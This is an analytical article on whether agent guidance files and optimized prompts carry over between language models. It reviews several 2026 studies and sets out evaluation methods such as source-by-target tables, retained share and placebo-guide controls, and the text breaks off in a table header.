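Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which Opus 4.6 solved the task but took more than twice as long, or used more than twice as many tokens, as in a comparison run. In 67 of these, the cause was that the agent treated the file's checklist as compulsory and checked its work excessively. Some of the 182 runs would presumably have failed under a tighter limit on time or steps, or with a slower target model under the same limit.

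### The probe-and-refine study

Shepard and Albrecht tuned a set of guidance files for code repositories on Qwen, tested them on Qwen, and later gave them unchanged to Nemotron. Software teams write such files to tell coding agents how to run the tests and where to find things.

Probe-and-refine tuning starts with a short "static" file that combines a summary of the repository's structure with general advice, such as running the smallest relevant test first. Qwen then generates ten bug-fixing tasks for the repository, attempts each one in a single response, evaluates its own attempts and proposes edits to the file. A program applies up to five edits per round and keeps the file under 3,000 characters. The process lasts three to five rounds.

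The invented bugs are separate from the benchmark's tasks, which largely rules out leaked test items. Answers could still have leaked indirectly, because Shepard and Albrecht built each file from a single version of the repository but used it for tasks from many versions. The code that Qwen worked from may already have contained fixes for some of the benchmark's bugs.

They tested the files on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 Python repositories. The agent issues one command at a time, for up to 200 steps, and has to produce a patch that passes the project's hidden tests. If this loop ends without a patch, the model gets a fallback prompt to write one in a single response. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

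| Guidance | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mean of four trials) | Nemotron-3-Nano (one trial) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 28.4% |
| Static file | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| File tuned on the same model | 33.0% | 27.0% |
| File tuned on Qwen | 33.0% | 13.2% |

In all four trials, Qwen did best with the tuned files, second best with the static files, and worst with no guidance. The tuned files helped because Qwen produced a testable patch on more tasks, 56.2% instead of 41.7%. The share of testable patches that solved the task stayed close to 60%.

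Nemotron, which is about the same size as Qwen, solved 66 tasks with Qwen's files and 142 without guidance. This drop of 15.2 points is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. The next table compares Nemotron's behavior with Qwen's files and with the files it had tuned for itself.

| Nemotron on 500 tasks | With its own files | With Qwen's files |
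|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 135 | 66 |
| Patches from the agent loop | 351 | 174 |
| Share of those patches that solved the task | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| Patches from the fallback step | 3 | 324 |
| Average steps per task | 39.2 | 81.0 |
| Turns of prose without a command | 1,252 | 2,141 |
| Tasks on which it got stuck repeating a command | 41 | 172 |

Shepard and Albrecht call the cause "compliance by analysis". They say Nemotron responded to Qwen's detailed instructions by describing what it would do instead of doing it. When the loop ended without a patch, the fallback step had to generate one from a long, unfocused history. These patches were long and often malformed, and none of the 324 solved its task.

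Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that Nemotron didn't finish. The loop produced 177 fewer patches with Qwen's files than with Nemotron's own. At a success rate of 38.5%, those patches would have solved about 68 tasks, close to the actual loss of 69. The steady success rate doesn't prove that Qwen's files left the quality of Nemotron's work unchanged, because the tasks it still finished may have been the easier ones.

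The explanation based on prose is weaker. Turns without a command rose by 71%, but Nemotron also took twice as many steps. If every turn counts as a step, the share of turns without a command fell from about 6.4% to 5.3%. The fourfold rise in repeated commands fits the collapse better, but doesn't fully explain it. Only 83 runs reached the step limit and 172 got stuck repeating commands, which together account for at most 255 of the 324 fallback patches.

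### Calibration or knowledge

Shepard and Albrecht conclude that their guidance files are calibrated to one model's behavior and don't contain transferable knowledge about the repository. Their experiment shows that Qwen's files disrupted Nemotron in this harness. The broader conclusion needs more evidence, because they tested transfer in a single trial and didn't give Nemotron's files to Qwen or Qwen's files to a third model.

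The harness matters too. A different one might have detected the repeated commands and prompted Nemotron to try something else, or prompted it for a command after a turn with only prose. Some unfinished runs might then have ended in a patch. The fallback step didn't itself reduce the number of tasks Nemotron solved, since the loop had already failed before that step ran.

Nemotron's results with its own files also weaken the conclusion. If poor fit were the whole explanation, those files should have helped, but Nemotron solved seven fewer tasks with them than without guidance. The tuning of Nemotron's files had largely stalled. It produced 78 edits, compared with 175 for Qwen's, and no new tasks or edits after the first round in five of the 12 repositories. This may be partly because Shepard and Albrecht had developed the tuning prompts around Qwen's output format. The experiment therefore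 has no good Nemotron guide to compare with Qwen's.

Perhaps Nemotron does badly with any detailed instructions, whichever model they come from. Length alone can't explain the harm, because Nemotron's own files averaged 2,295 characters and did less harm than the static files, which averaged 1,687. Qwen's files averaged about 2,750 characters, but they were also more specific and more demanding, and the experiment doesn't separate those properties from their fit to Qwen.

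Of the 104 lines that tuning added to the files for Qwen, 47% describe a procedure, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, 30% describe the structure of the code, and 23% set standards for the output, such as showing real test results. The lines about structure could in principle help any model, but some may be wrong. One points to a test file inside `django/core/tests`, whereas Django keeps its test suite in a separate top-level folder. Giving Nemotron only the lines about structure, after checking them, would be a much better test of whether knowledge transfers. Shepard and Albrecht propose the reverse test on Qwen, removing only those lines, but they haven't run it.

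Qwen's results show that a guide can fail even when the model stays the same. Shepard and Albrecht also ran Qwen with smaller step limits, testing each combination of limit and guidance once.

| Step limit | No guidance | Static file | Tuned file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.4% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| 50 | 27.6% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| 100 | 23.6% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 200 (mean of four trials) | 25.5% | 28.3% | 33.0% |

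At 50 steps, the tuned files did worse than the static ones and worse than no guidance. Shepard and Albrecht attribute this to the long routine the tuned files prescribe, which is to reproduce the bug, trace its cause and only then write a patch. Qwen often started the routine but ran out of steps before writing the patch. A target model that needs more steps for the same work could have this problem at 100 or 200 steps.

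Other studies contradict the conclusion as a general rule. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skill files developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised its pass rate by 40.5 points and those of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with the Opus files and 69.8% with files developed on itself, so a matched guide had some advantage, but most of the benefit carried over. Such large, uniform gains suggest that the files contained a lot of useful information about the tasks.

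*SKILL.PNG* (2026) optimized a text skill on Qwen3.5-4B and gave it unchanged to other models. The skill transferred weakly to both Nemotron-3 and Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the one it was optimized on. So a skill can transfer poorly even between models from the same provider.

Two guides for the same benchmark can also differ in how well they transfer. In the chess experiments, the prompt optimized for Jev 1.13 raised the scores of all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The prompt optimized for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave its source model the largest gain of any prompt but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. A guide can evidently contain both knowledge and calibration, and the harm from the calibration can outweigh the benefit of the knowledge.

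### How often models fail on the same tasks

If models mostly failed on the same tasks, advice based on one model's failures would at least address problems that the others have. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, measured how much failures overlap between models in AI meeting assistants, which answer questions about a meeting's transcript. Their system generates questions, scores the assistant's answers and uses the results to search for harder questions. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and counts a 3 or lower on either as a failure.

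Searches for failures in three GPT models, using 20 transcripts, found 1,047. Khairy and colleagues then asked the other models the same questions, including two models from outside OpenAI. The table shows how often one model's failures recurred on another.

| Model given the questions | Failures found on GPT-5.2-chat | Failures found on GPT-4.1 | Failures found on GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
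| GPT-5.2-chat | – | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | – | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54% | 53% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 52% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 62% |

There were only 124 questions (11.8%) that all five models failed on. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three GPT models, failed on only 17% to 20% of the questions that the weaker two failed on, while they failed on 51% to 54% of the questions that it failed on. A guide based on GPT-4.1-mini's failures would therefore mostly cover questions that GPT-5.2-chat already answers well. Pooling failures from several models is one way to find the problems they share.

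Sharing a provider made little visible difference. GPT-5.2-chat's failures recurred as often on DeepSeek-V3.2 as on GPT-4.1-mini. Llama-3.3-70B failed on 62% to 67% of the questions whichever model they came from, so its results mainly reflect its poor performance on the whole set.

These rates probably understate the overlap, because some of the original failures were bad luck. Khairy and colleagues don't report how often a model fails again on its own questions. They appear to have counted the original failures without rerunning them, since GPT-5.2-chat's 177 original failures plus the 17% to 20% of the other models' failures that recurred on it add up to about 32% of the whole set, which matches its reported failure rate. If GPT-5.2-chat would fail again on only 70% of its own 177 questions, a recurrence rate of 54% on another model would be high.

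Two models that fail on the same question may also make different mistakes and need different advice. Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker accounted for 19.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 10.7% of GPT-5.2-chat's, while invented action items accounted for 9.9% and 15.8%, respectively.

### Whether shared failures explain transfer

In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) tested whether advice transfers between models because they fail on the same tasks. They used four small models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 4, that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning beforehand. For each model, they collected tasks on which reasoning had turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. GPT-5.4-mini explained each change, and GPT-5.4 condensed the explanations into an improvement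 guide, a short advisory prompt about 56 tokens longer than the original instructions.

The researchers then tried each model's prompt (the source) on the other three models (the targets), using unseen tasks and no written reasoning. They divided each target's original failures into shared failures, where the source model had also been wrong, and target-only failures, where the source model had been right. A failure counted as rescued if the target answered correctly with the source model's prompt. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, and the average rescue rates.

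| Type of task | Gain from own prompt | Gain from another model's prompt | Shared failures rescued | Target-only failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which error a program raises | 6.0 | 4.4 | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| Writing code | 3.6 | 2.7 | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 | 30.1% | 52.3% |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 22.7% | 48.6% |
| **All** | **3.5** | **1.3** | **21.3%** | **47.3%** |

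On all four types of task, prompts fixed failures unique to the target model more often than failures it shared with the source model. We would expect the opposite if shared failures were the main reason that prompts transfer. Faisal and colleagues suggest that shared failures are often just hard tasks, and that a source model that solves a task is more likely to have produced a prompt containing the fix.

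The rescue rates are not enough to establish the second suggestion. The models answered each task once per prompt, with some randomness, and were not run a second time without the new prompt. To see how much this could matter, suppose that two models each have a 10% chance of solving each of 100 hard tasks and a 70% chance of solving each of 100 easy ones. The table shows how many tasks the target would be expected to fail, and how many of those it would be expected to solve on a second try with nothing added to the prompt.

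| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Total | Solved on a second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failures | 81 | 9 | 90 | 14.4 (16%) |
| Target-only failures | 9 | 21 | 30 | 15.6 (52%) |

An empty prompt would therefore appear to rescue 16% of the shared failures and 52% of the target-only ones, which is close to the real pattern. The second rate is higher because the target-only group contains more easy tasks, which the target often solves on another attempt anyway. The real figures for predicting a program's input also suggest that rescues happen by chance. That task has the highest rescue rates in both columns, yet transferred prompts slightly lowered its average score, so the targets must have lost at least as many correct answers as they gained.

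The average gains are better evidence than the rescue rates because they include losses as well as repairs. Transferred prompts improved the score in 48 of 60 comparisons on predicting errors and in 34 of 48 on writing code, so some of the advice helps other models. How closely two models' right and wrong answers coincided hardly predicted how much a prompt transferred between them would improve the score (rank correlation 0.10, p = 0.13).

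The overlap between two models' failures, as Faisal and colleagues measure it, is the same in both directions, so it can't alone predict when prompts will help in one direction and hurt in the other. This happened with Gemma-4-E4B and the smaller Gemma-4-E2B. Prompts from Gemma-4-E4B raised Gemma-4-E2B's score by an average of 4.2 points, but prompts from Gemma-4-E2B lowered Gemma-4-E4B's score by 2.4 points.

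## Measuring how much of a gain belongs to the source model

The spreadsheet guide added 19 points for the first model, whose failures it was written from, and 10 for a second model. Most of the 9-point gap exists because the first model makes more mistakes that advice can fix, and only part of it comes from the match between the guide and its source. Suppose the team had also written a guide from the second model's failures. It would have covered misread dates and wrong sheets but not early stops, because the second model never stopped early. If the advice worked as well as before, this guide would add 10 points for the second model and 16 for the first, so the first model would still gain 6 points more.

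To measure how much of a gain is specific to the source model, a team needs at least two guides, written from different models' failures. If the team tests only one guide on several models and the source model gains most, it can't tell whether the guide fits that model better or the model simply has more room to improve or responds more strongly to any advice.

### The source-by-target table

A source-by-target table has one row for each source model and one column for each target model, and each cell holds a gain. In this invented example, a team wrote one guide from model A's failures and another from model B's, then tested both guides on both models with the same unseen items.

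| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guide from A's failures** | 12 | 5 |
| **Guide from B's failures** | 8 | 7 |

Write $D(s,t)$ for the gain of target $t$ with the guide from source $s$, so that $D(A,B) = 5$. A simple model treats each gain as a sum of separate effects:

$$D(s,t) = m + a(s) + b(t) + c\,[s=t] + \varepsilon(s,t).$$

The bracket equals 1 when source and target are the same model and 0 otherwise. The term $m$ is the average gain from a guide based on a different model. The term $a(s)$ measures how good the guide from source $s$ is in general, and is positive if that guide helps every model more than the average guide does. The term $b(t)$ measures how responsive target $t$ is, and is positive if that model gains more than average from every guide. Both $a$ and $b$ average zero across the models. The term $c$ is the own-model advantage, the part of a gain that exists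 only because source and target are the same model. The error term $\varepsilon$ covers chance and anything peculiar to one pairing.

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that A's guide does 7 points more for A than for B. In the model, this difference is $c + b(A) - b(B)$, the own-model advantage plus A's greater responsiveness. In the second row the guide comes from B, so the own-model advantage works in B's favour, and A's 1-point lead is $b(A) - b(B) - c$. Subtracting 1 from 7 leaves $2c = 6$. Comparing the two guides on each target gives the same answer:

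$$c = \frac{(12-8)+(7-5)}{2} = 3.$$

Of the 7 points, 3 are the own-model advantage. The other 4 arise because A responds more strongly to the two guides, gaining 10 points on average while B gains 6.

In a complete table of any size, the least-squares estimate of $c$ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the other cells, here 9.5 − 6.5 = 3. For the two spreadsheet guides, the same calculation gives an own-model advantage of 1.5 points, far below the 9 points apparent from the first guide alone.

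A single column can also mislead, because its guides may differ in general quality. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested four prompts on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that answers questions about images. The prompt optimized on Qwen3.5-4B itself averaged 75.0 across eight benchmarks, while three prompts optimized on other models with the same method averaged between 71.5 and 73.1. The lead of 1.9 to 3.5 points could come from optimizing and testing on the same model, or the other three prompts could be worse on any model. All three transferred prompts still beat the 70.3 average of a prompt that a different optimizer, TextGrad, produced on Qwen3.5-4B, so the optimizer seems to have mattered at least as much as the source model in this case.

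Prompts developed on different source models can differ greatly in general quality. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as each of six models allowed, then ran every shortened prompt on all six. Only the prompts shortened for gemma-2-9b-it and Mistral-Small-24B worked on every other model. On the other five models, they averaged 96.7% and 88.8%, respectively, on a measure of how well the output met the stated constraints. The paper's explanation is that some source models still worked after the shortening had removed content that other models needed.

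### Assumptions and noise

The calculation assumes that the effects add up in percentage points. This can't hold near the top of the scale, where a model that already solves 97% of the tasks can gain at most 3 points from any guide. The calculation also assumes that the own-model advantage is the same size for every model. If it isn't, the estimate is an average that may not match any one model's advantage.

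Two models are too few to check these assumptions, because the formula has as many adjustable quantities as the table has gains and always fits perfectly. Three models give nine gains and six adjustable quantities, so a poor fit is at least possible.

The formula also ignores how similar the two models are. If A and B come from the same provider and behave similarly, a guide written from A's failures may suit B unusually well. This raises the off-diagonal scores and makes the own-model advantage look smaller than it would with models from different providers.

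The diagonal cells are the easiest to inflate. If a team tests a model's own guide on the items used to develop it, or picks the best of several drafts by that model's test score, some of the false gain ends up in $c$. The guides also need similar effort. If a team spends a month on A's guide and an afternoon on B's, the guides will differ mostly in general quality, but any extra tailoring to A will increase the own-model advantage.

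Noise is a serious problem in small tables. If a model solves about 60% of 200 test items, the score from one run has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The own-model advantage in a two-by-two table has the same standard error if the errors are independent, so an estimated advantage of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Running every guide on the same items reduces the noise somewhat, and larger tables and repeated runs reduce it further.

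*Surrogate Fidelity* shows how noisy the result for a single pair of models can be. It tested prompts from 11 models on one another, using 400 language-inference questions. When given another model's prompt, a model kept its baseline answer on 90.4% of the questions on average, so about 38 answers changed. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, chance alone would typically move a pair's result by about 1.5 points in either direction, slightly more than the average loss of 1.4 points. The average over all 110 transfers is therefore more reliable than any one of them.

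The researchers also stress that the table is asymmetric, meaning that moving a prompt from one model to another has a different effect from moving a prompt the other way. This asymmetry says nothing about the own-model advantage. In the additive model, the difference between the two directions is

$$D(s,t) - D(t,s) = [a(s)-a(t)] - [b(s)-b(t)],$$

apart from error, and $c$ does not appear in it. One good guide or one responsive model is enough to make a table asymmetric.

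### When another model's prompt works better

In the experiment by Faisal and colleagues, four small models gained an average of 3.5 points with their own prompts and 1.3 with another model's, which gives a direct estimate of 2.2 points for the own-model advantage. The advantage was 0.9 points for writing code, 1.5 for predicting a program's output, 1.6 for predicting errors and 4.2 for predicting a program's input. The models came from two families, two from each, and these figures might have been larger if all four had been unrelated.

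Even if models do better on average with their own prompts, some may do best with a prompt optimized on another model. *PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) optimized a prompt on each of five models for Navigate, a task in which the model must say whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point. The method has the model rewrite its prompt and keeps versions that raise the probability it assigns to the correct answers. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly with each prompt, with results for its own prompt in bold.

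| Source of the prompt | Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-1.5B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | **0.580** | 0.612 | 0.708 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.568 | **0.772** | 0.792 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.700 | **0.800** | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.852 | **0.960** | 0.972 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.860 | 0.956 | **0.980** |

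The results table from Zhao and colleagues contradicts their claim that prompts "consistently perform best on the originating model". LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.800 with its own prompt, 0.852 with the one from Qwen2.5-14B and 0.860 with the one from Qwen2.5-32B. The smallest Qwen model did equally well with its own prompt and the largest Qwen model's. The two larger Qwen models did best with their own prompts, but by only one or two questions out of 250. Only DeepSeek-1.5B did clearly better with its own prompt, which beat the next best by 18 questions.

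These are scores rather than gains, but a complete table of scores gives the same own-model advantage, because converting to gains subtracts the target's unguided score from every cell in its column, which changes $b(t)$ but not $c$. The models averaged 0.818 with their own prompts and 0.771 with the others', so the own-model advantage is about 4.8 points. Removing DeepSeek-1.5B reduces the advantage to 2.8 points. The assumption that all models share one advantage fits badly here, since DeepSeek-1.5B scored 13.8 points higher with its own prompt than it averaged with transferred ones, while LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.3 points lower.

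The additive model can plausibly explain LLaMA's result. Each source model helped write its own prompt, and the larger Qwen models may write better prompts. A generally better prompt can more than make up for the missing own-model advantage. LLaMA's 6-point improvement is 15 questions in what looks like a single run, so part of it may be luck.

Even the 4.8 points may be too high. According to the paper, a fifth of the questions, up to 50, were used to optimize the prompts and the rest to test them. Navigate has 250 questions, which should leave 200 for the test. But every score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 250, and many are impossible with 200 questions. The scores therefore seem to include the questions used for optimization, on which a model's own prompt has an unfair advantage.

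### The chess study

Lesort and colleagues used chess puzzles, which are easy to score and replace. For each move, a model receives a position and a list of legal moves and has to choose the best move. Each puzzle requires one to five moves, and the model must get them all right to solve it. The researchers ran six optimizers on eight models from seven providers. Every search started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed rewrites for the optimizers that needed them.

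The optimizers BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch add solved puzzles to the prompt as examples and leave the instruction unchanged. COPRO changes only the instruction. MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA can do both, although GEPA's most successful prompts consisted mainly of long chess instructions. The table shows each model's results on the test puzzles with its best optimizer, averaged over three optimization runs.

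| Model | Solved with the starting prompt (%) | Solved with its best optimizer (%) | Gain | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 | 0.06 | SIMBA |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | 2.03 | GEPA |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | 1.97 | GEPA |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | 0.65 | GEPA |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | 1.79 | GEPA |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 | 7.57 | SIMBA |
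| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.72 | 0 | none |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.74 | 0.84 | SIMBA |

Only Jev 1.13, Qwen3.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had statistically significant gains. For GPT-5.6 Luna, two optimizers returned the starting prompt unchanged and the other four lowered the average score.

In the transfer experiment, the researchers took the prompt that scored highest for each of seven models in a single test run, and ran each prompt three times on all eight models. Luna, the eighth model, was only a target because its selected prompt was still the starting prompt.

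Only the prompt optimized on Jev 1.13 improved every other model. The smallest gain was 0.18 percentage points, or one of the 559 test puzzles. The largest was on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.49% to 17.59%, or about 17 more puzzles. That score is higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro's average with any optimizer run on DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. With the starting prompt, Jev 1.13 solves half as many puzzles as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so optimizing on a weaker model can still yield a good prompt for a stronger one.

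The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite harmed five of the seven other models, so its general quality in the additive model is poor. Its large gain on Flash Lite must come from that model's responsiveness, an own-model advantage or something specific to this pairing of prompt and model.

One such peculiarity is that Flash Lite seems to benefit much more from worked examples than from written chess advice. The four optimizers that gave it solved puzzles as examples raised its score by 6.1 to 7.6 points, while COPRO, which changes only the instruction, raised it by 2.8, and GEPA by 0.7. Flash Lite had no significant gain from any other model's prompt, but several of those models had done best with GEPA. A prompt made for Flash Lite may therefore suit it because of the kind of prompt it is, regardless of which model it came from. Transferring prompts from the same optimizer for every source model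 would separate the effect of the source from that of the optimizer.

Other models' prompts produced significant gains on Qwen3.8, Jev 1.13, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evidence for Haiku 4.5 is weak because the model gave identical answers in all its repeat runs. That left no variation to test against, and the researchers marked any nonzero difference as significant. They also didn't correct for the number of tests. With 49 transfers and a 5% threshold, two or three would pass by chance even if no transferred prompt had any effect. The tests also compare repeated runs on the same puzzles, so they don't show whether a gain would hold on new ones.

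Choosing each prompt by its test score also favours the source model. The winner, chosen from up to 18 prompts, may have won partly because it happened to suit these 559 puzzles on that model. Running it three more times removes the luck of a single run, but not the luck of suiting these puzzles. Leaving Luna out as a source has a similar effect, because its own cell in the table would have shown a gain of zero. Both choices would make an estimate of the own-model advantage from this table too large.

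### Retained share

A company that already has a guide for one model may want to know how much it would lose by reusing it instead of writing a new one. The retained share answers this by dividing the gain from the transferred guide by the gain from a guide made for the target:

$$R(s,t) = \frac{D(s,t)}{D(t,t)}.$$

A share of 1 means the old guide works as well as a new one. If the target's own guide helps, a negative share means the old guide does harm. In the invented example, model A retains 8/12 (0.67) of its gain with B's guide, and B retains 5/7 (0.71) with A's.

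*SkillRevise* includes the counts needed to calculate this share for four models on 57 tasks. It compares each target model's runs with no skill file, with a file revised in response to that model's own failures, and with the file revised for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 wrote and revised all the files.

| Target | Solved with no skill | Solved with its own skill | Solved with GPT-5.5's skill | Retained share |
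|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 (28.07%) | 41 (71.93%) | 33 (57.89%) | 17/25 = 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 (24.56%) | 38 (66.67%) | 27 (47.37%) | 13/24 = 0.54 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 16 (28.07%) | 33 (57.89%) | 19 (33.33%) | 3/17 = 0.18 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 6 (10.53%) | 26 (45.61%) | 11 (19.30%) | 5/20 = 0.25 |

GPT-5.5's files helped all four models, which retained from about a sixth to two thirds of the gain. The lower figures are imprecise. Kimi-2.6 solved only three more tasks with GPT-5.5's files than with none, so three more successes would have doubled its share.

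The comparison may favour the transferred files because it covers only the 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, which leaves out files that had failed GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.7, the effect is probably small. Of all 86 tasks, it solved 16 without a skill and 44 with its own. If these counts come from the same runs as those for the 57 tasks, it solved none of the other 29 without a skill and three with its own. Even if it had solved none of those 29 with GPT-5.5's files, the share over all 86 tasks would be 17/28, or 0.61.

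A larger problem is that the researchers revised each file on the same task they used to score it, which favours the models' own files. The target first tried the task with a draft file. If it failed, GPT-5.5 read the transcript and test results, changed the file and let the target try again, up to three times. The reported result is that of the best version. A model therefore had up to four attempts with its own file, but only one with the transferred file. If a model solves a task 30% of the time with any reasonable file, the chance of at least one success in four independent tries is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. This would make the transferred file look much worse than an equally good one made for the target.

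Extra chances alone probably don't explain the whole difference. When the researchers removed the diagnosis of failures but kept the limit of three revisions, GPT-5.5 solved 28 of the 86 tasks, compared with 53 under the full method. The revisions evidently fixed real problems, but those problems were on the tasks being scored, so the gains may not extend to new tasks. Qwen-3.6-Plus solved nine of the 86 tasks with the first drafts and at least 26 with the revised files. A fair comparison would freeze both sets of files and run each once on new tasks of the same kind.

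The harness differed too, with GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex and the targets in Anthropic's Claude Code, so part of the missing gain may come from the change of software. These counts also don't show how much of the missing gain is an own-model advantage, because the researchers tried each target's own files only on that target. The shortfall $D(t,t) - D(s,t)$ equals $c + a(t) - a(s)$, apart from error, so those files could have been better in general or only better for the model they came from.

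The retained share becomes erratic when the target model's own guide adds little. In Faisal and colleagues' experiment, transferred prompts lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points both for predicting a program's input and for predicting its output. The models' own prompts had added 3.5 points for input but only 0.8 for output, so the retained share, calculated from the average gains, is −0.2 for input and −0.9 for output. The share can also exceed 1. Jev 1.13's chess prompt added 3.10 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose own best optimizer added 1.79 on average, giving a retained share of 1.7. Reporting the gains alongside the share prevents such figures from misleading readers.

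### Ratios of raw scores

Some researchers measure transfer by dividing the target model's raw score by the source model's, which counts everything the target could already do without the guide. *SKILLADAM* (2026), which presents a method for improving skill files over several rounds, uses such a ratio. It optimized skills on GPT-5.5, gave them unchanged to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and defined retention as GPT-5.4-mini's score with a skill divided by GPT-5.5's score with the same skill.

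The flaw is clearest on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based simulation. GPT-5.4-mini completed 73.1% of the tasks without a skill and 66.4% with a skill from SkillOpt, a competing method. Although the skill lowered the score, the published retention is 76.1%, because retention is calculated by dividing that 66.4% by the 87.3% that GPT-5.5 scored with the same skill.

The last column of the next table shows what the retention would be if GPT-5.4-mini had received no skill. The other figures are for SkillAdam's skills.

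| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, no skill (%) | GPT-5.4-mini, with skill (%) | Gain | Published retention | Retention with no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 75.9 | 78.9 | 3.0 | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| DocVQA | 71.4 | 91.2 | 19.8 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 | 65.0 | 28.9 | 80.1% | 44.5% |
| ALFWorld | 73.1 | 82.8 | 9.7 | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 14.7 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 48.9% | 21.7% |
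| OfficeQA | 22.1 | 55.8 | 33.7 | 77.4% | 30.7% |

On SearchQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the skill added 3 points and retention is 90.2%, but an empty file would give 86.7%. On LiveMathematicianBench, the skill more than doubled the score, yet retention is the lowest of the six, mainly because GPT-5.4-mini is much weaker than GPT-5.5 at this kind of mathematics.

SkillAdam's skills improve GPT-5.4-mini's scores on all six benchmarks, which is good evidence that they carry over to that model. The gains are larger than SkillOpt's on every benchmark except SearchQA. But these results aren't enough to calculate the retained share, which would also require testing skills optimized on GPT-5.4-mini itself.

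## Testing on providers not used in development

A source-by-target table requires a separate guide for every source model, and most teams have only one guide. They can still check whether it helps models not used in its development by setting aside at least one held-out provider, a company whose models they never use to write, choose or revise the guide.

### The procedure

Suppose the spreadsheet team has access to models from five providers. It could run the test like this:

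1. Choose two providers to hold out, and record the choice before reading any failures.
2. Write the guide from the failures of the other three providers' models on the development items. Use only those models and items to choose between drafts.
3. Freeze the guide. After this point nobody changes the text, even to correct an obvious mistake.
4. Run every target model on the unseen test items under three conditions: with no guide, with the frozen guide, and with a placebo guide, which is generic advice of the same length and layout. Keep the temperature, tools, step limit and other settings the same in all three.
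5. Publish the results for every target, including those whose scores fell.

A team that picks the held-out providers after reading transcripts may unintentionally pick ones whose models fail in the same ways as the source models. Publishing the results for every target model guards against another form of the winner's curse. If a guide has no effect and the team tests it on six models, with a standard error of 3 points for each gain, the largest measured gain will still be about 3.8 points on average.

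Settings must match across the three conditions for one model, but they sometimes have to differ between models. In their chess experiments, Lesort and colleagues capped Qwen3.8 at 512 tokens per move and Muse Spark 1.2 at 16,384. Muse Spark used about 8,200 on average, so a 512-token limit would have cut off most of its answers.

### What the placebo guide adds

A long guide can change a score simply because it makes the prompt longer. With a placebo guide $p$, a team can split the gain into two parts:

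$$\text{gain}(m,g) = [S(m,p) - S(m,\varnothing)] + [S(m,g) - S(m,p)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding text of that length and layout. The second is the effect of the advice itself.

*Signal or Noise?* (2026) separates the effect of length from the effect of the advice in skill files for web development. Claude Sonnet's score fell by 4.2 points with the files and by 3.3 points with irrelevant text of the same length, so most of the loss came from length. For two of the other models, extra length did almost no harm, and the advice itself lowered the score. A guide that is too long needs shortening, while one with harmful advice needs better advice, but testing only with and without the guide doesn't show which problem it has.

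In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), models passed 68.3% of data-science tasks without help, 67.5% with skill files and 66.9% with equally long guidance about office supplies. The pass rate was 0.6 points higher with skill files than with the office-supplies guidance, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +3.4, so there is no sign that the skill files' content helped.

Comparing a guide with irrelevant text, such as a passage about office supplies, shows how much unrelated text distracts the model. Generic advice, such as a reminder to check the work before finishing, is a tougher comparison because it may help a little by itself, so a guide that beats it must contain something more useful than encouragement to be careful.

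### How distant the target should be

Some targets give stronger evidence than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Target | What a gain there rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
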